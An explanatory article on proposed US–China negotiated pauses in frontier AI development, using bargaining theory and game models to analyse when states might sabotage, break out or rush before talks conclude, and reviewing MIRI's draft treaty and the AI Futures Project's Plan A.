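# Negotiated pauses in frontier AI development and the risk of unilateral pre-emptive action

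## What a negotiated pause is and what acting first means

A negotiated pause in frontier AI development is an agreement between states, or between the companies that build AI, to temporarily stop or cap work on the most capable systems. No states have yet negotiated one. If the United States and China agreed to discuss one, each would have to decide whether to wait for the talks to finish. Waiting might lead to a deal that spares both countries a dangerous race, but a country that waited might also learn months later that the other had kept building in secret or had sabotaged the waiting country's data centres.

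A government that fears this outcome has a reason to act before its rival does, even if it would have preferred the deal. Researchers disagree about whether talks on a pause would strengthen or weaken that reason. There is no AI case to examine, so much of the evidence comes from analogies with nuclear weapons and other arms negotiations.

### Pauses, slowdowns and standstills

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, and the work of building their successors. Because the frontier moves every few months, a treaty would have to limit something negotiators can measure rather than name a particular model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article from late 2026, describes two approaches. Governments could restrict what goes into development, such as how much computing power ("compute") developers use or how far they let AI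 automate AI research. Or developers could keep building at full speed but hold finished models back for longer safety tests before release. A release delay is not a pause, because capabilities keep growing internally, and those worry a rival government more than the products on sale.

A pause can mean slowing AI development rather than stopping it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, has proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", which according to Axios' *First look* would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he repeated the request and called an outright pause "both infeasible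 and undesirable".

Whether a limit acts as a slowdown or a pause depends on how advanced each party already is. A cap on training compute stops a developer that has reached it, but lets a developer below it continue until it reaches the same level. This is one reason a leading state may resist a cap that a trailing state would welcome.

Full agreements take time to write, especially the part on verification, which is how each party checks that the others keep their word. Parties can first agree on a standstill, a temporary commitment to leave things as they are while they negotiate the rest. For example, they might promise not to start any training run larger than their largest so far. The negotiating window runs from the start of talks until they succeed, fail or reach their deadline, whether or not a standstill is in place.

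A company can also pause by itself. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, and that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January. A unilateral pause places no duty on rivals and gives them no right to inspect. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, criticized Anthropic on this point, saying that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see training begin. In a negotiated pause, each party stops on condition that the others stop, and the terms can let each party check that the others have done so.

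### Three ways of acting first

Acting first means any unilateral move that a party makes before the talks conclude.

One way to act first is to attack or sabotage a rival's AI programme. In the late 2000s the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm to destroy centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. A state could aim similar malware at a data centre's cooling systems.

Another is breakout, which means resuming the paused activity, secretly or openly, to gain a lead. For instance, a state might sign a standstill but go on training a larger model in an undeclared data centre.

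The remaining way to act first is to speed up development before the freeze. A developer that expects a cap in January might start its biggest training run in December.

Rushing makes sense only before a freeze begins and breakout only afterwards, while an attack can come at any time. An early standstill therefore prevents rushing but also makes a breakout possible. Because rushing breaks no promise, it is easy to defend in public and may tempt parties who would never consider cheating on a signed agreement, let alone bombing a data centre.

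A state acts pre-emptively when it attacks because it believes the other side is about to act. For example, it might learn that a rival will launch a cyberattack tomorrow and strike tonight. A state acts preventively when it attacks because it expects the other side to grow stronger later. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 to rule out a future nuclear attack from Syria, although none was imminent.

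Most fears about AI concern preventive action, since the danger lies in systems nobody has built yet. A preventive attacker usually has time to see whether diplomacy will remove the threat, while a pre-emptive attacker thinks it has days or hours. Talks about a pause could turn a preventive situation into a pre-emptive one. A government that had tolerated a slow rise in its rival's power might strike at once if it became convinced that a breakout was days away.

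Who counts as a party also matters. In the United States, companies build frontier AI, and a company can rush or break out but is very unlikely to bomb a competitor. Foreign governments, however, may not distinguish much between an American company and the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points to the US government's military AI awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. It also cites research showing that after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, Chinese military researchers treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. A training run that a company starts for commercial reasons can therefore look to the Chinese government like an action by the US government.

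### Why a state might fight over AI

A government might risk war over software because it expects what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model helps build a successor that is better at AI research. Much of that research consists of writing and running code, so a model that codes well on its own can contribute to it.

A small lead could grow large if better models speed up research. In an invented example, a leader is seven months ahead of a follower, and any developer whose models reach a certain level of skill can do research twice as fast from then on. The leader gets there first and, in the seven months before the follower does, completes research that would have taken fourteen months at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too and stays seven months behind, but seven months now amounts to twice as much progress as before. If research speed doubles again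 at the next level, it amounts to four times as much.

The most extreme outcome in this reasoning is what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest, citing a forthcoming work by Coates, define it as a state's ability to secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The routes they list include new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and highly skilled influence operations. They use "trampling" for the worst case, in which a state with such an advantage threatens another country's survival. A government that expected to be trampled might accept some risk of nuclear war to stop its rival in time.

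There are good reasons to doubt each step. AI cannot yet build its own successor, as Amodei says, though he adds that it may be able to in the near future. Each gain in capability requires a multiple of the compute that the last one needed, so faster research may run into a shortage of chips. Followers also learn from leaders, which narrows the gap. Even a very large lead in AI would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can still destroy its enemy's cities unless the enemy's AI helps to find the submarines or stop the missiles. An advantage is decisive only if the leader can reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it finds acceptable. Coates concludes that the technical conditions make this unlikely.

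The risk of attack, though, depends on what the rival government believes, and it may believe the more alarming version. American developers have somewhat encouraged that belief. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a public paper on competition with China, says that AI will soon be powerful enough "even to alter the balance of power among nations".

Patell and Guest break the fear down into three beliefs that an adversary of the United States may or may not hold: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would want to use it to trample others. A government that gave each belief even odds, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of being trampled at one in eight, which is very high for the loss of one's country. The adversary might also expect any American advantage to be temporary, in which case it could decide to wait. Scholars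 disagree on how likely preventive conflict is, given these considerations. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the low one.

### How far ahead the United States is

The size of the lead affects how tempting each move looks. ChinaTalk relays the most thorough estimate, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months and puts the true lead at about nine.

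Part of China's position depends on American work. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy datasets cheaply once they are no longer new, and copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. IFP, a think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have roughly sixteen times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about thirteen months. It estimates that distillation removes about half of that lead. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if China could not follow the United States at all. The evidence for these figures is thin, and other estimates vary a good deal.

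If American developers stood still and Chinese developers kept up their present pace, China would catch up within a year. It would probably take longer than the nine months a simple calculation gives, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". A company that pauses therefore has more to fear from its American rivals than from China.

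A gap of this size leaves both governments uneasy. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief gives China less reason to attack and more reason to keep racing or to cheat on a freeze. American officials and advisers want a bigger lead before they would feel safe slowing down, but when the researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian suspects that no lead would be enough, because feeling safe depends more on perceived threats than on benchmarks.

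### Where things stand in December 2026

The heads of leading companies have moved some way towards proposals for a pause or slowdown. On 30 November Amodei asked for the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily on safety grounds. The same day OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Some developers have already held back their own work.

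Governments have not gone as far. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would not affect the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement limits how armed forces use AI but does not restrict its development. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with China, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or when they would be negotiated. None of these outcomes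 is a pause, and neither government has announced talks about one.

### Four positions

Views on a negotiated pause and the risk of pre-emptive action fall roughly into four camps. Advocates of a verified pause, such as the AI Futures Project, argue that inspections remove the reason to act first, because neither side has to fear that the other is secretly ahead. Advocates of deterrence argue that the threat of sabotage keeps rivals negotiating. Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which anyone who tries to dominate AI can expect rivals to disable the project. Those who want the United States and its allies to stay ahead, as Anthropic does, argue that a pause would give an authoritarian rival time to catch up. Advocates of reassurance, including Patell and Guest, argue that states can make an attack less likely without halting development, by showing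 restraint and keeping communication open in case something goes wrong.

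## Why a party might act before talks conclude

An attack, a breakout or a rush before a freeze harms both sides in some way, so two governments that understood their position should be able to find a deal they both prefer. Political scientists have long asked why governments sometimes fight instead. They developed their answers with armies and territory in mind, but much of the reasoning applies to AI if the dispute is over future power rather than land.

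### Why a bargain usually exists

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts with two people who have to split $100. They can agree on a split or fight. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each person more than $30 therefore leaves both better off than fighting.

The same holds for two states. A deal gives state 1 a share of the thing in dispute, from 0 to 1, and state 2 gets the rest. If state 1 would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c1 and c2, war is worth p − c1 to state 1 and 1 − p − c2 to state 2. State 1 therefore prefers any deal that gives it more than p − c1 to war, and state 2 prefers any deal that gives state 1 less than p + c2. The bargaining range lies between these two points, and its width is the sum of the costs.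 With an even chance of winning and costs of 0.15 each, it runs from 0.35 to 0.65.

Fearon measures the losses from war relative to what a state could gain, so the same damage matters less when the potential gain is larger. A government that thinks AI will decide who dominates the century will see a narrower bargaining range than one that thinks AI is another profitable industry, even if both expect the same losses in a war.

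The model also assumes that the parties can divide the prize. A decisive strategic advantage looks hard to divide, since only one state can have it. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even if nobody can divide the prize, both states would do better to draw lots for it, at the odds a war would give them, than to fight. The obstacle is that the loser could still go to war.

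### When striking first pays

Some states are more likely to win a war if they attack first. Fearon compares two such states to gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone, because no one will enforce it. Traders can build trust through repeated dealings because each can punish the other for cheating, but a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate. A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently powerless is in much the same position.

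Let pf be state 1's chance of winning if it strikes first, and ps its chance if state 2 strikes first. State 1 will hold back only if the deal gives it at least pf − c1. State 2 will hold back only if the deal gives state 1 no more than ps + c2. A deal can satisfy both only if

pf − ps ≤ c1 + c2

In words, the gap between the two winning chances must be no larger than the two sides' summed costs of conflict.

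Suppose a state's chance of winning is 0.6 if it strikes first and 0.4 if the other side does, a gap of 0.2. If conflict does each side damage worth 0.15 of the prize, state 1 needs at least 0.45 and state 2 will concede up to 0.55, so both would accept an even split. If the damage is only 0.05, as it might be with covert sabotage, state 1 needs at least 0.55 and state 2 will concede no more than 0.45, so no deal satisfies both. They would still do better on average with an even split than with a fight, but whoever struck first could expect 0.55 instead of 0.5.

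Fearon finds that lower costs for the attacker narrow the bargaining range but do not close it on their own, and that the commitment problem arises only if attacking also improves the odds of winning. Malware that delays a training run by a month may cost the attacker almost nothing but also change very little. The worrying case is a low-cost operation that could permanently end a rival's lead.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often eliminate every bargain both sides would prefer to war. European leaders in 1914 seem to have held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer, and who would strike first became a pressing concern only late in the crisis. He thinks it more plausible that these advantages narrow the range of acceptable bargains, which makes other causes of war harder to manage.

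Secrecy is one reason a party might act before talks conclude. In 1904 Russian leaders refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because they did not believe Japan would dare to attack. The Japanese had much better intelligence, and their chief of staff put their chances of winning at fifty-fifty if they attacked at once. Had Russia known this, it might have offered better terms. But Russia had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to succeed. A government with a secret AI capability would face the same difficulty in talks about a pause. Its rival may demand too much if it doesn't know about the capability, but revealing it would show the rival what to copy or attack.

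### When power is shifting

Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself not to use a future advantage. Suppose state 1 is weak this year and will be strong next year. It would promise to limit its demands next year in return for being left alone now, but nothing will stop it from demanding more once it is strong. State 2 knows this and may attack now, even though each side understands the other perfectly. It may fear the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger rival, even if it does not expect an invasion.

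Powell works out how big a shift in power has to be. Bargaining fails when the shift within a single period exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is whatever remains to be shared once each side has been promised as much as it could secure by fighting. In his simplest case, states that care almost as much about the future as about the present will fight if

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning from one period to the next and d is the fraction of the prize that a war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys three tenths, the rise must be about 43 points. If it destroys half or more, no rise is enough, because a chance cannot go up by more than 100 points.

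This is why nuclear deterrence matters so much to the argument. Fearon returned to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He expects deterrence to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match people at most important tasks. He reasons that a defender could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle warheads past a missile shield, and that the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. He concludes that a decisive first-mover advantage is too unlikely to justify pre-emptive attacks. His argument is strong against open war between nuclear powers but weaker against covert sabotage, which destroys far less and which the attacker may hope to keep below the level that would bring nuclear retaliation.

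The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. In Powell's model, if war destroys a tenth of the prize, a sudden 40-point rise in one side's power would lead to war, but ten steps of 4 points each need not, because the parties could adjust their deal after each step. A slowdown that broke a leap in AI capability into smaller steps could therefore help to keep the peace, even if the leader ended up just as far ahead.

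Negotiations over a pause are also unusual because the parties are bargaining over the source of their own future power. Powell discusses cases such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where giving up territory would have weakened a party in the next round of bargaining. He also describes a model of Fearon's in which concessions do not lead to war as long as each changes the balance of power only slightly. War can come when a concession takes a party past a point where the balance shifts sharply, such as a mountain pass. In AI, that point might be the level at which models can do most AI research by themselves. A cap set just above that level would let one party gain the advantage without breaking the agreement.

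Fearon argues that a rising state can remove others' reason to attack it by limiting the sources of its own strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains for this purpose. A pause by the leading AI state would be a similar limit, but only if its rivals could rely on it. In 1914, Russia might have wished to promise Austria and Germany not to push too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

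### When each side fears the other's fear

Powell's analysis implies that when striking first gives an advantage, a state that chooses to negotiate shifts power to its rival by giving it the next chance to strike. The state may then worry more about what its rival expects than about its rival's aims.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling asked whether this kind of worry could feed on itself even if both sides were rational. He illustrates it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

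In Schelling's numerical example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Neither side has a reason to attack unless the other might do so anyway, through irrationality or by mistake. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking in this way, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If the chance is 80 percent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

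Schelling found that, in this model, the parties' fears add nothing to the original risk up to a threshold, which is 50 percent with these numbers. Past that threshold, attack becomes certain rather than gradually more likely. One unreliable party is enough to cause this, because the other will attack in self-defence and the unreliable party, knowing that, will attack too.

Fearon is sceptical that such fears cause many wars. He says that if both sides prefer peace and are afraid only of each other's fear, they should be able to resolve the problem by talking. He also cites Powell's earlier argument that rational adversaries cannot fall into this spiral at all. This counts in favour of negotiations, which give governments regular occasions to talk. But a rival leader's assurances cannot remove the risk of an attack that happens by mistake or without orders.

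Schelling also noticed that a state can gain by making itself less able to surprise its enemy, or even by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He compared this to two business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By the same reasoning, a government that wants a pause might gain if a rival's data centres were harder to sabotage.

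### A test for waiting

None of these models specifies how likely talks must be to succeed before a party should wait for them. The test below is an illustration with invented numbers and is not taken from the literature. It scores each outcome for one party from 0 (it loses everything at stake) to 1 (it gets everything it wants), after subtracting any losses from acting.

- A is the value of acting now.
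- B is the value of acting at the end of the window if talks fail.
- D is the value of a deal.
- q is the chance that the talks produce a deal.

Waiting is worth qD + (1 − q)B. It pays if that is at least A, so, as long as a deal is worth more than acting late, the chance of a deal must be at least

(A − B) / (D − B)

Suppose a party values acting now at 0.5 (A), waiting only for the talks to fail at 0.3 (B), and a deal at 0.7 (D). It likes the deal best, but it loses 0.2 if it waits and the talks fail, perhaps because its rival will have moved further ahead. It should wait only if it thinks a deal is at least 50 percent likely. If a standstill keeps B at 0.45, that threshold falls to 20 percent. The party may be no more hopeful about the talks, but it has less to lose if they fail.

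A party that thinks a deal is as likely as not values waiting under the standstill at 0.575. If it also sees a 20 percent chance that the rival will strike first during the window and leave it with 0.1, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.575 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.48. Acting now is worth 0.5, so the party acts even though it would prefer a deal.

| Chance of a deal needed for waiting to pay | No fear of a first strike | 20 percent fear of a first strike |
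|---|---|---|
| No standstill (B = 0.3) | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| Standstill (B = 0.45) | 20 percent | 60 percent |

A party that has a standstill and sees a one-in-five chance of being attacked needs better odds of a deal to keep negotiating than a party with neither the standstill nor the fear. A government trying to keep talks alive may therefore achieve more by reducing its rival's fear of a first strike than by improving its offer. The fear is also partly mutual, because a government that learns its rival is close to acting has more reason to act itself.

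### Deadlines and long windows

B depends on how long the window lasts. Suppose there is no standstill and the party loses 0.05 for each month of delay. It needs a 20 percent chance of a deal for a one-month window, 50 percent for four months and 60 percent for six. A longer window usually gives negotiators a better chance of success, but it helps only if that chance rises faster than the chance the party needs.

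A standstill slows the loss from delay, but the total risk of a first strike still grows the longer talks last. If the risk is 5 percent a month, it reaches about 14 percent after three months and 19 percent after four. With the standstill and even odds of a deal, the party can tolerate a total risk of about 16 percent, so it would wait three months but not four.

A short window can also give parties a reason to act early, because the chance of a deal, q, changes as the talks go on. If the talks are failing in the final week, q may be close to zero. Each side may then suspect that the other will act on the last day, which gives both a reason to act the day before.

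*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies a general result from game theory to AI. If two players are tempted to cheat each other and know how many rounds they will play, both will cheat in the last round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows which round will be the last, cooperation can survive as long as the players care enough about the future.

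This suggests that a standstill with a fixed expiry date is riskier than one that continues until a party gives notice. But the period after notice would also be dangerous. A long notice period would give a government more time for a last attempt at a deal, but also more time to prepare an attack.

### Talks held to gain time

A government may also negotiate with no intention of agreeing. In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), Fred Iklé used the term "side effects" for the benefits a government can get from talks without a deal, such as time or information about the other side. Eric Min's *Words of War* (2025) makes a related argument, describing how governments use wartime talks to stall and regroup.

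Fearon gives the example of July 1914, when the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference to mediate between Austria and Serbia. He did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, which might have cost him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turned British opinion against Germany. Because of this pretence, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

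Under the test, a party gains from delay if its B is greater than its A. A developer that is catching up quickly might be in this position, and it would benefit from talks whether or not they succeeded. It would want its rival to believe that a deal was likely. Suppose the rival thinks the chance of a deal is 50 percent when it is really 10 percent. Without a standstill, the rival thinks waiting is worth 0.5, but it is really worth 0.34. With a standstill, waiting is worth 0.475 even at the true odds, so the rival loses very little by being misled. The standstill no longer protects the rival if the developer that lied about the talks also secretly breaks it.

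Friendly statements are weak evidence of sincerity. Fearon shows that if a state loses nothing by making a statement, it will say whatever gets it the best treatment, so its rival learns nothing from the statement. A government that stopped a valuable training run and let its rival confirm this would give better evidence of good faith than one that agreed to a date for the next meeting.

### States outside the talks

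A deal between two states may be worth little to a third. Suppose a country with its own AI programme believes that a cap agreed by the United States and China would keep it permanently behind them. If it values the deal at 0.4 and acting now at 0.5, it will not wait even if the talks are certain to succeed. The same is true of a party inside the talks that values a deal less than acting now because it expects to win the race.

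An outsider could also wreck the talks. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that an attacker might be able to keep a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination secret. If a data centre failed during US–Chinese negotiations, each government might suspect the other before it suspected a third country.

Negotiators can make the deal more valuable to an outsider by inviting it to join, or by offering it money or access to AI. They can also make acting alone less valuable by protecting their data centres or threatening to retaliate. Either approach adds issues or parties to the negotiation and may lengthen the period in which a party could act before talks conclude.

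### Game models of the AI race

The research organisation RAND has published two sets of models that deal with AI directly. In one, by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to safety. A country that accelerates is more likely to develop AGI first, but if either country accelerates, both face a more dangerous AGI.

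Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40, and that a country keeping to the baseline has a 20 percent chance of beating a rival that accelerates. If both keep to the baseline, each can expect 70. A country that accelerates alone can expect 88, minus the loss that acceleration causes both countries. If that loss is less than 18, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If the loss is more than 18, neither wants to be the first to accelerate, but each still wants to accelerate if it thinks the other will.

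Agreement about the dangers is not enough to sustain a pause. Two governments that both believe a race would be disastrous may still race if neither can tell what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues therefore think that cooperation needs some way to verify restraint. In the multi-round version of their model, cooperation is also easier when AGI is less likely to arrive in any given round, because the ordinary returns from careful development then matter more. Governments that expect AGI within months have less reason to be patient.

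In the first model in Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control over AI.

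Repeated play can support cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues but makes matters worse in Root's. The two studies agree that shared danger makes restraint attractive, but neither can establish how much danger governments believe there is. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and payoffs, which is far from true of the United States and China.

### What the models leave out

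Many states have been in the conditions Fearon describes and stayed at peace. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that those conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The test for waiting can similarly identify when acting looks tempting, but it cannot predict whether anyone will act.

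Governments also misjudge their position. A leader may badly overestimate the rival's AI or the chance of an attack, and acting on that false fear would then pass the test. Schelling similarly wrote that even if fear does not spiral between rational players, people may sense that a situation is explosive "and respond by exploding".

The models mostly treat a state as having one set of goals. In practice, a president may want a signed agreement before an election while the armed forces want to keep a secret programme. Powell shows that shifts of power between domestic factions can cause a war that a unified state would have avoided. Domestic politics can also make a promise more believable, because a leader who has publicly committed to a pause may lose support at home for breaking it.

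Finally, attacking another country in peacetime is usually illegal, and many leaders would think it wrong. The test can include these objections only by lowering A. If they reduce A from 0.5 to 0.4, and there is no standstill or fear of a first strike, the minimum chance of a deal needed to make waiting worthwhile falls from 50 to 25 percent. The test does not apply to a leader who would never order such an attack.

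## The case that a verified pause removes the reason to act first

Supporters of a verified pause want to end the race that gives a trailing government its reason to attack. Planned Obsolescence's blog post *Total research transparency would be nice* describes one such proposal as an arms control deal between the United States and China. The deal would let each country take the time it needs to make its systems safe without worrying that the other would cut corners and race ahead.

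The models of preventive war support this reasoning, because a halt that both sides can verify nearly eliminates the shift in power due to AI. Two governments could then distrust each other completely and still have no reason to fight over AI.

Some supporters add that a country would gain nothing by building superintelligence first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call the incentive to cheat illusory in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect developers to build superintelligence before learning how to control it, in which case the country that won the race would probably lose everything along with everyone else.

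A government that believes a breakout would lead to human extinction has no reason to attempt one, but it has a very strong reason to stop anyone else who does. It might bomb a data centre that it thought was about to cause extinction, even if it would tolerate a rival's lead in an ordinary arms race. The risk of a pre-emptive attack therefore depends heavily on how a pause agreement deals with suspected violators.

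### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a full treaty for a halt that could last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and at first hold the only two seats on its Executive Council, which would act by consensus. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules.

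The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and does not restrict runs below 10²² FLOP. For runs in between, developers would have to show their code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Existing models could receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

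The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the main cap is below the size of training runs that developers in both countries have already completed. It would stop the leader and the follower at the same moment, whereas a higher cap could let the follower catch up.

To enforce the cap, governments would need to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the small clusters outside these facilities could do little harm. At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the operator's reported work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

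Better algorithms would undermine the cap, because they have cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about two thirds each year. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for American and Chinese officials to interview many of them and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. They acknowledge that a few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers would be harder to find.

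### What a party may do to a suspected violator

Under the draft, a country that suspects a violation first complains to the accused country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaint can then go to the Executive Council, which can demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or order an inspection of a suspicious site. If it orders an inspection, the accused country must let inspectors in within 24 hours.

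But the United States and China both sit on the Council, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. An innocent government would have good reason to consent, since a veto would look like an admission of guilt. It might still refuse if the site held an unrelated military secret.

Article XII allows attacks, which the draft calls Protective Actions. A party may sabotage AI development with cyber operations, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force. The party must have credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to do so. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first.

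The text does very little to stop a party from attacking on suspicion. That party decides for itself whether its evidence is credible. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and its consensus rule would let the United States or China block a finding against itself. In an emergency, a party need not try the milder measures first, and Article XII does not require the five-day consultation before an attack. Scher and colleagues hope the timetable is short enough that parties will wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement could force them to.

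The definitions make an attack even easier to justify. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is building superintelligence. By its own figures, 10,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, before the accused country had to acknowledge a complaint. A party could therefore call almost any large violation an emergency. A model slightly above the cap would be no more dangerous than many that the public already uses. In that case there would be time for five days of consultation, but a frightened government might not wait to find out how large the training run was.

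Parties also promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action. In Fearon's model, this reduces the losses a state can expect from striking first and so narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to conflict. Scher and colleagues reply that states can already claim a right of self-defence, and that an explicit threat deters cheating better than an implicit one. Written conditions may also make abuse easier to recognise. Their draft makes an attack harder to justify when the target complies and can prove it, but easier when the target cannot prove compliance.

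A country that leaves the agreement faces the same threat. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This addresses the concern that a state could use the notice period to prepare a breakout, but only if the state cooperates. If it refused, its rivals would have a year to consider an attack.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It presents its recommendation as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), writing up an interview with *Plan A* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a US president choosing this course in 2028 or 2029.

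The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, says that the deal should work even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat.

Plan A would slow AI development for several years before the main pause. From the early 2030s, both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. The pause would last until about 2040, or longer if they had not solved the problem.

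The paper estimates that governments would find about 98.5 percent of existing chips. Its worst-case assumption is that a government has hidden the rest and is using them to train dangerous military AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, such a project would need more than a decade to reach the point where AI research rapidly speeds itself up. If intelligence agencies found it in its third year, the other side would still have at least seven years to respond.

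That long response window makes a pre-emptive attack unnecessary, so the estimate matters a great deal. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains.

A much more efficient algorithm could also shorten the window. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked what would keep a deal stable if both governments knew how to run superintelligence on too few chips for the other to detect. The commenter tentatively suggested that each government might refuse to run it for fear of losing control. The deal would then depend on what each government believed, and inspections would no longer help.

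Plan A argues that China would agree because it shares American fears about AI and is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the concessions likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also the most likely to make Washington refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 percent.

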